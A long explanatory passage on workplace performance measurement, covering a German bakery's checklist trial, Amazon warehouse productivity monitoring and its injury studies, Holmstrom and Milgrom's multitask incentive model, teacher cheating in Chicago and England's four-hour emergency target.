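They tested the first explanation with the daily protocol, the longer of the two tasks. If the saved time mattered, sales should have risen most in the stores that had spent longest on the protocol, or at the hours when staff used to fill it in. Neither happened. Staff in the stores without the lists did not rate their newest colleague as better trained, although the chief operating officer had suggested using the time for training. These tests are indirect and fairly imprecise, so they do not rule out some benefit from the extra hour.

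The evidence on trust comes mainly from a survey half a year into the trial. RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire*, a summary by the researchers' institute, gives the average scores on a seven-point scale. Agreement that head office and staff trusted one another averaged 5.5 in the stores without the two checklists and 5.2 in the others. Commitment to one's own store averaged 5.1, compared with 4.8 in the others. Only 35% of workers answered, though the response rate was similar in both groups.

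The share of Google reviews that praised fast service rose from 0.7% to about 1.7%, and the share that praised the shop's appearance rose from 1.6% to 3.0%. However, average star ratings did not change, and the mystery shoppers found no clear improvement in appearance. Service may also have become faster simply because staff had more time.

The researchers then estimated that 21% of the rise in sales was associated with the rise in trust, but the standard error was 34 percentage points, and they rightly call the estimate inconclusive. Lower turnover did not explain the rise in sales either.

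The chief operating officer told staff in the message that the firm trusted them, so the trial cannot separate the effect of removing the two lists from the effect of saying so. The researchers accept that the wording may have contributed, but doubt that it could have raised sales for ten months. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people reacted badly to control when the experimenter presented it negatively, but hardly reacted when the experimenter presented it neutrally. An owner who removes a checklist without expressing trust in staff might therefore see a smaller effect.

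### One list abolished, one restored

In January 2022 the chain abolished the operational checklist in every store. It also brought back the daily protocol, including in the stores that had done without it for ten months.

Staff opinion explains the difference. On a seven-point scale, store managers who had lost both lists rated the decision to drop the operational checklist 6.0 on average, but rated the decision to drop the daily protocol only 3.1. Workers' average ratings were 5.7 and 4.9. None of these managers had replaced the operational checklist, but some had replaced parts of the protocol with informal notes to the next shift, for instance that someone was ill or that nobody had cleaned the oven.

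Employees used the operational checklist to confirm that they had behaved properly, which they already knew. The protocol gave the next shift information it did not have, so its entries were useful even if nobody at headquarters read them. But the trial cannot separate the effects of removing each list, because every selected store lost both at once. The firm restored the protocol because staff wanted it, without evidence of how that would affect sales.

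The gap in sales should have closed once all the stores had the same lists again. It narrowed from 2.7% to 1.6%, and the difference in departures among trained staff disappeared. The researchers take this as support for their findings, but the support for the sales result is weak. Both sales estimates have standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points, so the change could easily be noise.

Applied to all 145 stores for ten months, the estimated gains come to about €1.85 million, or 59 times the roughly €31,000 of staff time spent on the project. Counting only the stores that dropped the lists, the ratio is about 30 to 1. Both ratios depend on the uncertain estimate for sales, but removing a form costs so little that even a much smaller gain would have paid for it.

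The chain did not tailor the lists to each store, although its regional managers seemed able to tell which stores had no use for them. It saw no clear harm from removing the lists in the other stores, and running two sets of procedures would also have cost something. The chain was still not using the operational checklist in September 2022, when the researchers last spoke with it formally.

### Trials in which measurement helped

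The trial is unusual because most field experiments on monitoring have found that it improves performance. Friebel and colleagues list five. In a call-centre experiment that Daniel Nagin and colleagues published in 2002, the company varied how often it checked up on its staff. Suspected bad calls fell when it announced more checks, though some workers behaved well however little it checked. The other four, including studies of schoolteachers, airline captains and public transport in Kenya, added monitoring, whereas the German chain cut its checklists from 22 to 20. These results needn't conflict, since the first check on a job may improve performance far more than the twentieth.

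Checklists became famous through surgery and aviation, especially after the surgeon Atul Gawande published *The Checklist Manifesto*. In the model, *k* is enormous in those fields because a forgotten step can kill someone, whereas a badly placed doughnut does little harm. Even in medicine, the evidence for checklists is less uniform than the book's fame suggests. A 2011 review of hospital safety checklists by Ko, Turner and Finnigan has "Limited Evidence of Effectiveness" in its title.

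Some of the same researchers had earlier found that rewarding staff on a simple measure could raise sales in a different German bakery chain. The chain had 193 shops and 1,300 employees, and was losing ground to the discounters Aldi and Lidl, which had started selling fresh bread. From April to June 2014 it offered teams in half of its shops a bonus for beating a sales target. *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) found that sales and customer numbers both rose by 3%. Wages rose by 2.2%, and each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of profit.

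Sales are a crude measure because they cover only part of what a bakery chain wants, leaving out whether staff are friendly and how long they stay. Yet the unmeasured parts of the job did not visibly get worse. The working-paper version, *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2015), found no adverse effect on staff turnover or job satisfaction, and the result held up in a check for gaming. Customers did not spend more per visit, although management had wanted staff to sell them extra items. The researchers think teams served people faster at busy times. The test lasted only three months, however, so slower damage might not have shown up.

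Several features of the bonus probably helped. It depended on sales, which are hard to record without a paying customer, but a team can sign a form without serving anyone well. The bonus also went to the whole team, so an employee lost nothing by leaving her own task to help with a queue. Staff were free to decide how to reach the target, whereas the operational checklist prescribed details such as where to put the tongs.

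The bonus had no effect in shops where "mini-jobbers" did more than a fifth of the work, Friebel said in Goethe University Frankfurt's interview *Promoting Team Spirit with Bonus Payments*. These part-timers could not receive the bonus because earning more than €450 a month would have ended their tax exemption. Their colleagues could have shared the money with them but did not. The bonus also did little in small country shops with few customers, where staff had hardly any influence on sales. The chain extended the scheme to all its shops, then sold or closed those in unattractive areas where sales had not risen even when staff worked more efficiently.

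## What do warehouse productivity measures count, and what do they omit?

The German bakery's checklists took up working time, and an employee could sign one without doing what it described. A warehouse scanner largely avoids both problems. It registers each item as the worker handles it, so counting takes her no extra time, and a scan normally means that an item really moved. But the count doesn't record how she lifted the item, or whether she left her own work to help somebody else.

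Much of the public evidence on how such a system works at Amazon comes from a critic of the company. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) is a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour and which Bernie Sanders chaired at the time. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, including several internal studies. The workers volunteered, so their accounts show how the system can affect a person but not how often it does. Amazon replied on its website that it cannot check anonymous stories and that 135 people are about 0.02% of its American workforce.

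### From scans to a warning

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots carry tall storage containers to the workers. A *stower* puts new stock into a container, and a *picker* takes out what customers have ordered. Software uses their scans to calculate a *rate*, the number of items they handle per hour. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they were expected to stow up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. On a machine that seals small packages, the expected rate was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds.

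Amazon also expresses the rate as *takt time*, the average number of seconds between scans. A rate of 300 an hour is a takt time of 12 seconds. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less across his shift, and that average included any time he spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for a broken machine. Some workstations display a timer that restarts with every scan.

Amazon counts longer gaps separately. By the definitions it gave the committee, *unknown idle time* builds up when someone is logged on but inactive, or is logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. Once it exceeds an hour in a shift, Amazon records *time off task*. The company previously started counting time off task after a gap of five minutes.

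A manager then has to decide what a gap meant. In December 2023 a worker in a warehouse of about a million square feet had 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning, and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back. The worker received a first written warning for the other 34. The software had measured the idle time correctly but had no record of the reason for it.

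Each week Amazon ranks people who do the same job in the same building by speed, and it may discipline the slowest 5%. Repeated warnings can end in dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. New staff are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020 workers could be disciplined only if they were also working at less than half the expected rate, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. If it does not, the slowest 5% can be disciplined however fast the whole building works.

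Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, adjusted for things like the season, so it asks only for what most people there already manage. But the committee's staff saw a whiteboard of expected rates when they toured a warehouse, and a worker gave them a photograph of another. Both accounts can be accurate, because the expected rate varies between buildings and from week to week, but a packer still has a number to reach on a given morning. By the end of 2024, four American states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to disclose such quotas.

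Amazon also adds to the pressure to optimise through games at some workstations, in which players advance by working faster and a leaderboard ranks them against colleagues. An internal auditing program reported to supervisors that people who used the games became 20% more productive over time. Amazon says the games are voluntary and make the work more engaging for those who like them.

### The stool and the second pair of hands

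Under Amazon's safety rules, workers should keep their hands between mid-thigh and mid-chest height where they can, and use a step stool for anything higher. Two people should lift any item weighing 50 to 100 pounds. These rules are sensible, but workers get no credit in their productivity rate for the time it takes to follow them.

Suppose a picker works at 300 items an hour, and the next item is above her head. If she stretches for it, she scans it after the usual 12 seconds. If she spends another 40 seconds fetching a stool, the scanner records one item after 52 seconds. The record would be the same if she had spent those 40 seconds looking at her phone. Ten such trips in a shift take nearly seven minutes and lower her count by about 33 items out of 2,700.

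That is only about 1% of her output, and it would not count as time off task under Amazon's definitions. But a small loss matters to someone already near the bottom of the ranking, and workers may not know exactly where the thresholds are. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that people were scared to take the time to get a stool. Another believed that getting one every time would count as time off task.

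Warehouse productivity measures omit the work of helping a colleague lift a heavy item. When two pickers lift a 70-pound item together, the one who scans it gets the credit. The helper's record shows a gap, even though she is doing what the safety rules ask. Several workers said that help was often unavailable, either for this reason or because nobody was nearby. One woman said that her managers refused her request for help with a 90-pound item stuck in a conveyor and told her to hurry. She lifted it alone and suffered three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs.

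The rate is a subset proxy here because Amazon wants items moved quickly but also wants its workers uninjured, as its safety rules show. Economists would say the picker is shifting effort from the unmeasured part of the job to the measured part, which she can do without being careless or dishonest. Unlike a bad scan, a strained back may take months to appear, and it is then recorded in the injury log, where nobody can connect it to the stools she didn't fetch.

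Besides speed, Amazon counts errors such as scanning the wrong item, and managers can discipline people for unsafe behaviour. However, a safety warning requires someone to see the unsafe behaviour, while the software checks every worker's pace all day. In an internal chart covering January 2019 to July 2020, warnings for low productivity were by far the most common kind.

### Project Soteria

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates and disciplining them for low speed, and it allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries in its warehouses fell about 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why.

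The team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It considered 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight workers lifted, and their previous injuries and disciplinary records. According to the documents that the Senate HELP Committee obtained, the factors most strongly linked to injury included the number of orders at a site, the number of items each person handled per hour and the total weight lifted. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team thought stress and fear of dismissal might explain this. It also estimated that every additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

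Soteria had extensive data but no experiment. The German bakery chain chose at random which stores would lose their checklists, whereas Amazon changed its policies everywhere at about the same time, during a pandemic that changed much else. A warning may frighten someone into working dangerously, but someone already in pain may also slow down, receive a warning and then report the injury. The data on time off are similarly ambiguous, because a worker with a sore back who can stay at home may recover there or may simply never report the injury.

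The team recommended that Amazon keep its pause on disciplining workers for working too slowly while the research continued, and test more flexible time off at some sites. Senior managers rejected both proposals. According to an internal report from August 2020, they wanted proposals to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" and on-time delivery. When Amazon resumed the discipline that October, it lowered the share of workers it could discipline from 5% to 3%, as the team had suggested, but it later restored the 5%.

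Soteria next looked for the fastest pace that would not increase injuries. It calculated that pickers' rate could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour, provided that Amazon also filled every position and increased unpaid time off by more than 600%. The solution also required many more disciplinary warnings, even though the same report had linked warnings to injuries. That result suggests that the model was better at describing past patterns than at predicting the effects of a new policy.

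More direct evidence comes from a small trial between April and June 2021, in which pickers at a warehouse in Washington state spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job. Strains and other *musculoskeletal disorders*, which affect muscles, joints and tendons, fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but by the end it was higher than at the start. The committee doesn't say how many injuries there were, so the fall may reflect only a few cases. Amazon has since said that it uses job rotation in some warehouses.

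### Are slow workers hurt more often?

In 2022 Soteria proposed leaving 10 to 15 seconds between one robot's departure and the next one's arrival, to give pickers and stowers short rests. Amazon's managers asked another internal group, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI, made up of economists, engineers and scientists, disputed that speed caused injuries. In its data, people who averaged 250 items an hour were injured at just over half the rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might have less skill and more "frailty", meaning an intrinsic likelihood of being injured.

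The Senate HELP Committee objected that the word "frailty" conflicts with a basic principle of ergonomics, that employers should fit the job to the person. That is a good objection to using frailty as an excuse, but it does not show that the statistical claim is false. Strong, experienced people may well work quickly and get hurt less.

A more serious difficulty is that injury also slows people down. One worker in Pennsylvania said he could pick 212 items an hour before he hurt his shoulder, and 55 several months afterwards. If he reports more pain, he will appear in the data as a slow, injured worker, although he may have been hurt while working fast. Core AI acknowledged this possibility, since it could not follow individuals over time. It also had no data on the rates workers were told to reach, and accepted in its report that a high target might make them rush and so increase injuries.

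The two teams were partly answering different questions. Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, but a manager setting a target needs to know what happens when the same person has to speed up. Amazon could have tested this by introducing the robot delays at randomly chosen workstations and counting the injuries. Core AI recommended against the proposed pilot because it wanted measures that would not substantially reduce productivity. Amazon dropped the pilot and instead tested more frequent health and safety meetings for new staff, which it concluded reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

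Another internal analysis from 2022, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses that handle small items, but weak or no correlation in several other parts of the business. An Amazon witness later criticised the analysis for ignoring factors such as how long people had worked there.

### A limit of 1,940 picks

Around 2021 a separate group ran Project Elderwand, a study of how many times a picker could repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back became too great. The group set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after an hour of breaks. The average picker was making 2,398 picks a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

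The documents give two estimates of the limit's effect that are hard to reconcile. The first is that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The second is that each additional 100 items in a shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. The limit would cut the number of picks by 458, from 2,398 to 1,940, so if the second estimate refers to relative risk, the risk would fall by only about 3% to 4%. The 19.1% figure equals the percentage cut in picks (458 ÷ 2,398), so it may describe how much less work people's backs would do, on the assumption that injuries would fall in proportion.

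The group proposed to enforce the limit with software that already suggested a 30-second break every hour. If a worker was on course to exceed 1,940 picks, the program would stop assigning them work until they had rested. The group planned only a preliminary trial to see whether the breaks disrupted operations, and warned that the trial would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. But according to testimony its lawyers cited to the Senate HELP Committee, technical problems prevented the software from enforcing the upper limit of 1,940. If pickers continued to exceed that limit, the trial is weak evidence on whether staying below it would protect their backs. Amazon could have tested the limit another way, such as by lowering the expected rate, but it did not adopt the limit. It kept the optional 30-second breaks, although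 an internal document said they had not demonstrably reduced recorded musculoskeletal injuries.

### Did injuries fall while speed rose?

Amazon calls the premise of the Senate report fundamentally flawed. It argues that if speed caused injuries, the two should rise together, yet between 2019 and 2023 it delivered faster while its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28%. The rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. Amazon describes Soteria as an outdated, unsound analysis that it never used, and Elderwand as a routine attempt to improve safety.

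The company also relies on a court case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, dismissed Washington state's citations against it for hazardous working practices. According to Amazon, the judge considered Soteria, found that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and was upheld on appeal. The ruling is important support for Amazon because the judge heard witnesses from both sides, unlike the readers of a Senate staff report. But the state's failure to prove its case does not show that the pace was safe.

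The argument from delivery speed is less persuasive. Amazon says parcels arrive sooner because it stores products closer to customers and has removed steps from their journey, not because it pushes people harder. If so, faster delivery is not evidence of how fast pickers work. Testing the claim that pace causes injury would require records of items handled per hour over the same years, and Amazon's reply does not include them.

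The injury figures also need careful interpretation. The table shows recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, as the Senate HELP Committee calculated or reported them from federal data.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between 2019 and 2020, and 2019 was an unusually bad year. Measured from 2017 instead, the rate had fallen by about 10% by 2023. The drop in 2020 coincided with the pause in speed discipline, and the rate rose again in 2021 after discipline had resumed, as Soteria would suggest. But the rate then fell for two years with discipline in force, so the pattern does not settle the question.

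Better equipment may explain some of the later fall. Amazon says it has introduced adjustable workstations and software that directs people to store and pick items between mid-thigh and shoulder height. It credits the software with an average improvement of 5% in the forces on the lower back and 7% in the forces on the shoulder. Pickers don't need the stool for items at waist height, so this change makes the safe movement quick as well.

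How Amazon's injury rate looks also depends on the comparison. In 2023 it was 6.54, well above the average of 4.8 for all American warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses because the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average. The committee replies that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000. Both can be true, since a few very large buildings can raise an average. But those 168 are about two-thirds of all American warehouses of that size, so Amazon's comparison group consists largely of its own buildings. When the committee excluded Amazon from the industry figures, it found that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon points out that the rate in its courier and delivery operations was 6.3, against an industry average of 9.7.

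The number of recordable injuries is itself a proxy for harm. An injury is generally recordable only if it needs more than first aid or forces someone to miss work or change duties. At one type of Amazon warehouse, staff documented more than 18,000 musculoskeletal disorders between 2018 and 2020, of which 5,775 were recordable. Many of the others may have been minor, but the committee suspects that on-site first-aid staff delayed sending people to doctors, which would keep some injuries out of the official count. Amazon denies this and says that a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

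The 75% fall in injuries that made workers miss a day of work is ambiguous for a similar reason. Injuries may have become less severe, or the company may have given lighter duties to more of the injured workers. Either would be good for a worker who would rather stay on the job, but only the first would mean that the warehouse had become safer.

### A measure for scanning too fast

In Amazon's French warehouses, an indicator called the "Stow Machine Gun" flags a stower for working too fast if she scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. A count of items per hour rewards such bursts of scanning, but someone working that fast has probably not looked properly at what she is putting away or where.

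The indicator detects only one way of sacrificing quality for speed, and it still does not capture the stool or the heavy box. At an expected 300 items an hour, the average gap is almost ten times as long as the threshold, so a stower can work fast enough to strain her shoulder without triggering the flag. If she learns where the threshold is, she can also avoid the flag by waiting 1.3 seconds and still not looking.

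It also required Amazon to watch people more closely. The French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, objected to this indicator and two others, one that flagged scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more and one that flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The regulator considered it unlawful to measure breaks so precisely that employees might have to justify each one. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over 'intrusive staff surveillance'* (2024) reports that the CNIL also thought the measure of scanning speed excessive and objected to Amazon keeping all the data and the resulting statistics for every employee.

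Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which partly annulled the decision on 23 December 2025, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). The court held that all three indicators were lawful, but upheld the objection to how much data Amazon kept. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court reduced the fine to €15 million. An employer in France may therefore use a measure like this to catch careless scanning, but has to limit how long it keeps the results. The court ruled on privacy law and did not decide whether the indicator reduces errors or injuries.

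### When packers overrule the computer

A warehouse can also learn what its measures omit by looking at when workers depart from instructions. At warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm designed to fill boxes efficiently told packers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing on average.

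The researchers distinguished two reasons why packers departed from the algorithm's solution. Sometimes the packer had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. For example, she can feel that a padded coat will compress into a smaller box, while the algorithm has only the coat's listed dimensions. In other cases, the packer used a larger box because she was unable or unwilling to reproduce the algorithm's arrangement, which was possible but awkward. The algorithm's calculation included the space in the box but not how hard it would be to fill.

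The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Forbidding overrides would have lost the packers' better solutions and left the awkward arrangements in place. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Packers still rejected the suggested box for nearly a quarter of these packages, so the new algorithm accounted for only some of their reasons for choosing another.

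## What happens when pay or discipline depends on the measurable part of a job?

Amazon's pickers describe skipping the step stool because fetching it makes them look slow. In economists' general model of this problem, rewarding a measure leaves the employer worse off even though the measure is perfectly accurate and nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage. Earlier theory had suggested that firms should usually tie pay to results, and that the main drawback was exposing workers to the risk of bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that most jobs involve several tasks, and that a bonus for one changes how a worker divides her attention among all of them.

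One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, writing and conversation. The model shows how the critics could be right even if teachers respond strongly to money.

### One baker and two kinds of effort

Suppose a baker divides her effort between speed, *a*, and care, *c*. The owner can measure speed by counting loaves, but she cannot measure care. The baker's personal cost of working, in money terms, is

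½(*a* + *c* − 10)<sup>2</sup>

The baker is therefore happiest doing ten units of work. She gets bored with less and tired with more. The owner's gain is *a* × *c*, so the owner gains nothing if either speed or care is zero.

Under a flat wage, the baker does ten units of work. She doesn't mind how she splits them, so she splits them equally, as the owner asks, and the owner gains 5 × 5 = 25.

Now the owner offers a bonus of 2 per unit of speed. The baker adds effort until the effort of another unit would outweigh the bonus of 2, which happens at 12 units. She puts all 12 into speed, because care is just as tiring and earns no bonus. The owner's gain falls to 12 × 0 = 0, and the owner owes the baker a bonus of 24. A smaller bonus would not solve the problem. At 0.1 per unit, the baker would work 10.1 units and still put them all into speed.

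The table also shows what the owner could achieve if she could measure care. It leaves out wages and bonuses, which only move money between the two of them.

| Pay scheme | Speed | Care | Owner's gain | Baker's cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 per unit of speed | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 per unit of speed and of care | 6 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 |
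| 10 per unit of speed and of care | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The flat wage achieves only half of the best possible result, which is shown in the last row. It is the owner's best choice only because she can't measure care.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who is renovating a house. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time, but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worth nothing without those qualities, the best contract has no reward for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why home renovation contracts rarely include such a reward, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

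### Why the result depends on substitutes

The baker abandons care completely because the two kinds of effort are perfect *substitutes*: a unit of either one tires her equally. In most jobs the conflict is weaker. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus that covers these cases too, as long as the worker still puts some effort into both tasks. Ignoring risk, it is

best bonus = value of one more unit of speed − (value of one more unit of care × care lost per extra unit of speed)

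Suppose an extra unit of speed is worth €3 to the owner and an extra unit of care is worth €4. If each extra unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, the best bonus is €1. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −€1, so the owner would ideally pay the baker to slow down. But speed and care can be *complements*. A baker who keeps her bench tidy may work faster and make fewer mistakes. If each extra unit of speed adds half a unit of care, the best bonus rises to €5, more than the speed alone is worth.

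This may help explain why the sales bonus at the German bakery chain did no visible damage. Serving a queue quickly is a large part of good service, so staff who pursued the bonus probably had little reason to neglect customers.

The worked case also assumes that care is indispensable. If the owner's gain were *a* + *c* instead, a bonus of 1 per unit of speed would raise it from 10 to 11 and cost the baker only ½. The case further assumes that the baker would work carefully without extra pay. An owner risks more by paying for speed if her bakers take pride in their bread, because a bonus can only reduce care they were already taking.

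Employers can sometimes avoid the conflict by redesigning jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A school could hire one teacher for basic arithmetic and another for discussion, but a bakery can't easily make one person responsible for how fast the dough is kneaded and another for how carefully.

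Some evidence on how firms pay people fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when they found individual sales hard to measure. In fast food, managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue. Franchisees also benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to protect it. But firms may have had other reasons for choosing these arrangements, and the comparisons don't show what happens to unmeasured work when an employer introduces a bonus.

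### How much can a distorted measure recover?

Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the mismatch between what the measure rewards and what the employer values, and risk comes from the luck in a worker's score.

Distortion can be described by the angle between what the owner values and what she measures. Suppose she values speed and care equally, which we can write as an arrow **v** = (1, 1), but measures only speed, so the measure is **m** = (1, 0). The angle *θ* between these arrows is 45 degrees. If the burden of effort on each task is half the square of that effort, and risk doesn't matter, the best bonus recovers a share cos<sup>2</sup>*θ*, here one half, of the possible surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the burden of the effort.

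Ideally, the baker would put one unit of effort into each task, producing a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. With a bonus of *b* per unit of speed, she supplies *b* units of speed and no care. The surplus is then *b* − ½*b*<sup>2</sup>, which reaches its maximum of ½ at *b* = 1.

In the general case, a bonus of *b* leads the worker to supply effort *b***m**, and the surplus is *b*(**v**·**m**) − ½*b*<sup>2</sup>|**m**|<sup>2</sup>. Its maximum is (**v**·**m**)<sup>2</sup> / 2|**m**|<sup>2</sup>. Dividing that by the ideal surplus, ½|**v**|<sup>2</sup>, gives cos<sup>2</sup>*θ*.

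Getting the weights wrong can do much less harm than leaving something out. A measure that counts speed twice as heavily as care, (2, 1), still recovers 90% of the surplus. But a measure does worse if people can raise it by doing something useless. Suppose a teacher can teach tested skills, teach untested skills or alter answer sheets, and each takes her the same effort. The school values these at (1, 1, 0), but the test rewards them at (1, 0, 1). The best bonus then recovers a quarter of the surplus, and it is half as large as it would be if altering answer sheets didn't raise scores.

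In this version, a bonus based on an incomplete measure is never worse than no bonus, provided the employer sets it correctly. Effort on one task doesn't make another harder, and a worker without a bonus does nothing, so a bonus can't reduce the worker's care. The baker already worked carefully under a flat wage, so a bonus could reduce that care. Which version better describes a profession depends on what its members do without a reward and how much work on one task takes away from another.

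### Teachers who altered the answers

Some teachers in Chicago altered answer sheets. Until 1996, schools there used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to tell teachers and parents how children were progressing. Then a new chief executive attached consequences to the scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached the national norm in reading, and the city could close a school that failed to improve and dismiss or reassign its staff. Students in certain grades also needed a minimum score to move up a grade.

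In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in students' answers to individual test questions from 1993 to 2000. They searched for classes with two unusual features. One was a large rise in scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, since correcting a child's answers does not teach her anything that would help on the next test. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a block of consecutive questions, or getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

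In most classes, suspicious answers and unusual score swings had little to do with each other. But the swings were much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and estimated that it affected 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on where they set the thresholds.

This is indirect evidence, so they tested the method in several ways. When they shuffled students into imaginary classes, they found no sign of cheating. When they altered the data by changing six consecutive answers to the correct ones for half of the students in a class, the method caught fewer than 60% of the altered classes. The true rate of cheating was therefore probably higher than their estimate.

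The most convincing test of the method for detecting cheating came in spring 2002, when Chicago let the researchers choose more than 100 classes to retest under supervision, a few weeks after the normal exam. The classes they most strongly suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city's average of 14.3. On the retest, that gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains, which averaged 20.6 points on the first exam and 21.1 on the retest, so the method could evidently distinguish cheating from good teaching.

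Incentives also affected cheating, mainly in low-scoring classes. In classes whose previous scores were one standard deviation below average, the two reforms raised the rate of suspected cheating by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 1.1% on any one test. High-scoring classes, which faced little risk from either reform, showed no significant change, and the average increase across all classes was too small to distinguish from chance. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to deal with two sets of correct answers. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat alone may have been enough to increase cheating.

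These results show that some professionals will falsify a measure under fairly mild pressure. They do not directly test Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction, because a teacher can alter answers without spending less time on discussion or writing. Jacob and Levitt cite other studies that found teachers moving away from untested material, as well as several suggesting that accountability improved achievement. Independent supervision of the exam would prevent much of the cheating at fairly low cost, but it would not detect whether teachers had neglected untested work earlier in the year, so that problem needs a different response.

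### Four hours in an English emergency department

Hospital doctors under a time limit seem to face a choice between speed and care. In the early 2000s the British government required emergency departments in England to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. From 2001 it also published annual star ratings for hospitals, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming.

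The organisations being assessed supplied much of the data, and nobody audited it systematically. Officially, 96% of patients were dealt with in time in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the gap is large.

Bevan and Hood also collected reports of gaming. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of admitting them, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. Relabelling trolleys didn't help patients, unlike bringing in extra staff, which presumably helped those who came during that period.

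One hospital's eye clinic met its target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Both kinds of appointment used the same doctors' time, so a slot given to a new patient was not available to an existing one. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

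Bevan and Hood concluded that they could not tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much unmeasured harm offset it. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye later studied what happened to the emergency patients, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target covered 95% of patients, and a hospital that missed it in a given week could be fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for a visit.

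The researchers had no systematic data from before the four-hour target and no group of hospitals without it, so they used the large spike in departures just before the deadline. They fitted a smooth curve to waiting times well away from the spike to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours, but left before then because of the target, left 59 minutes sooner.

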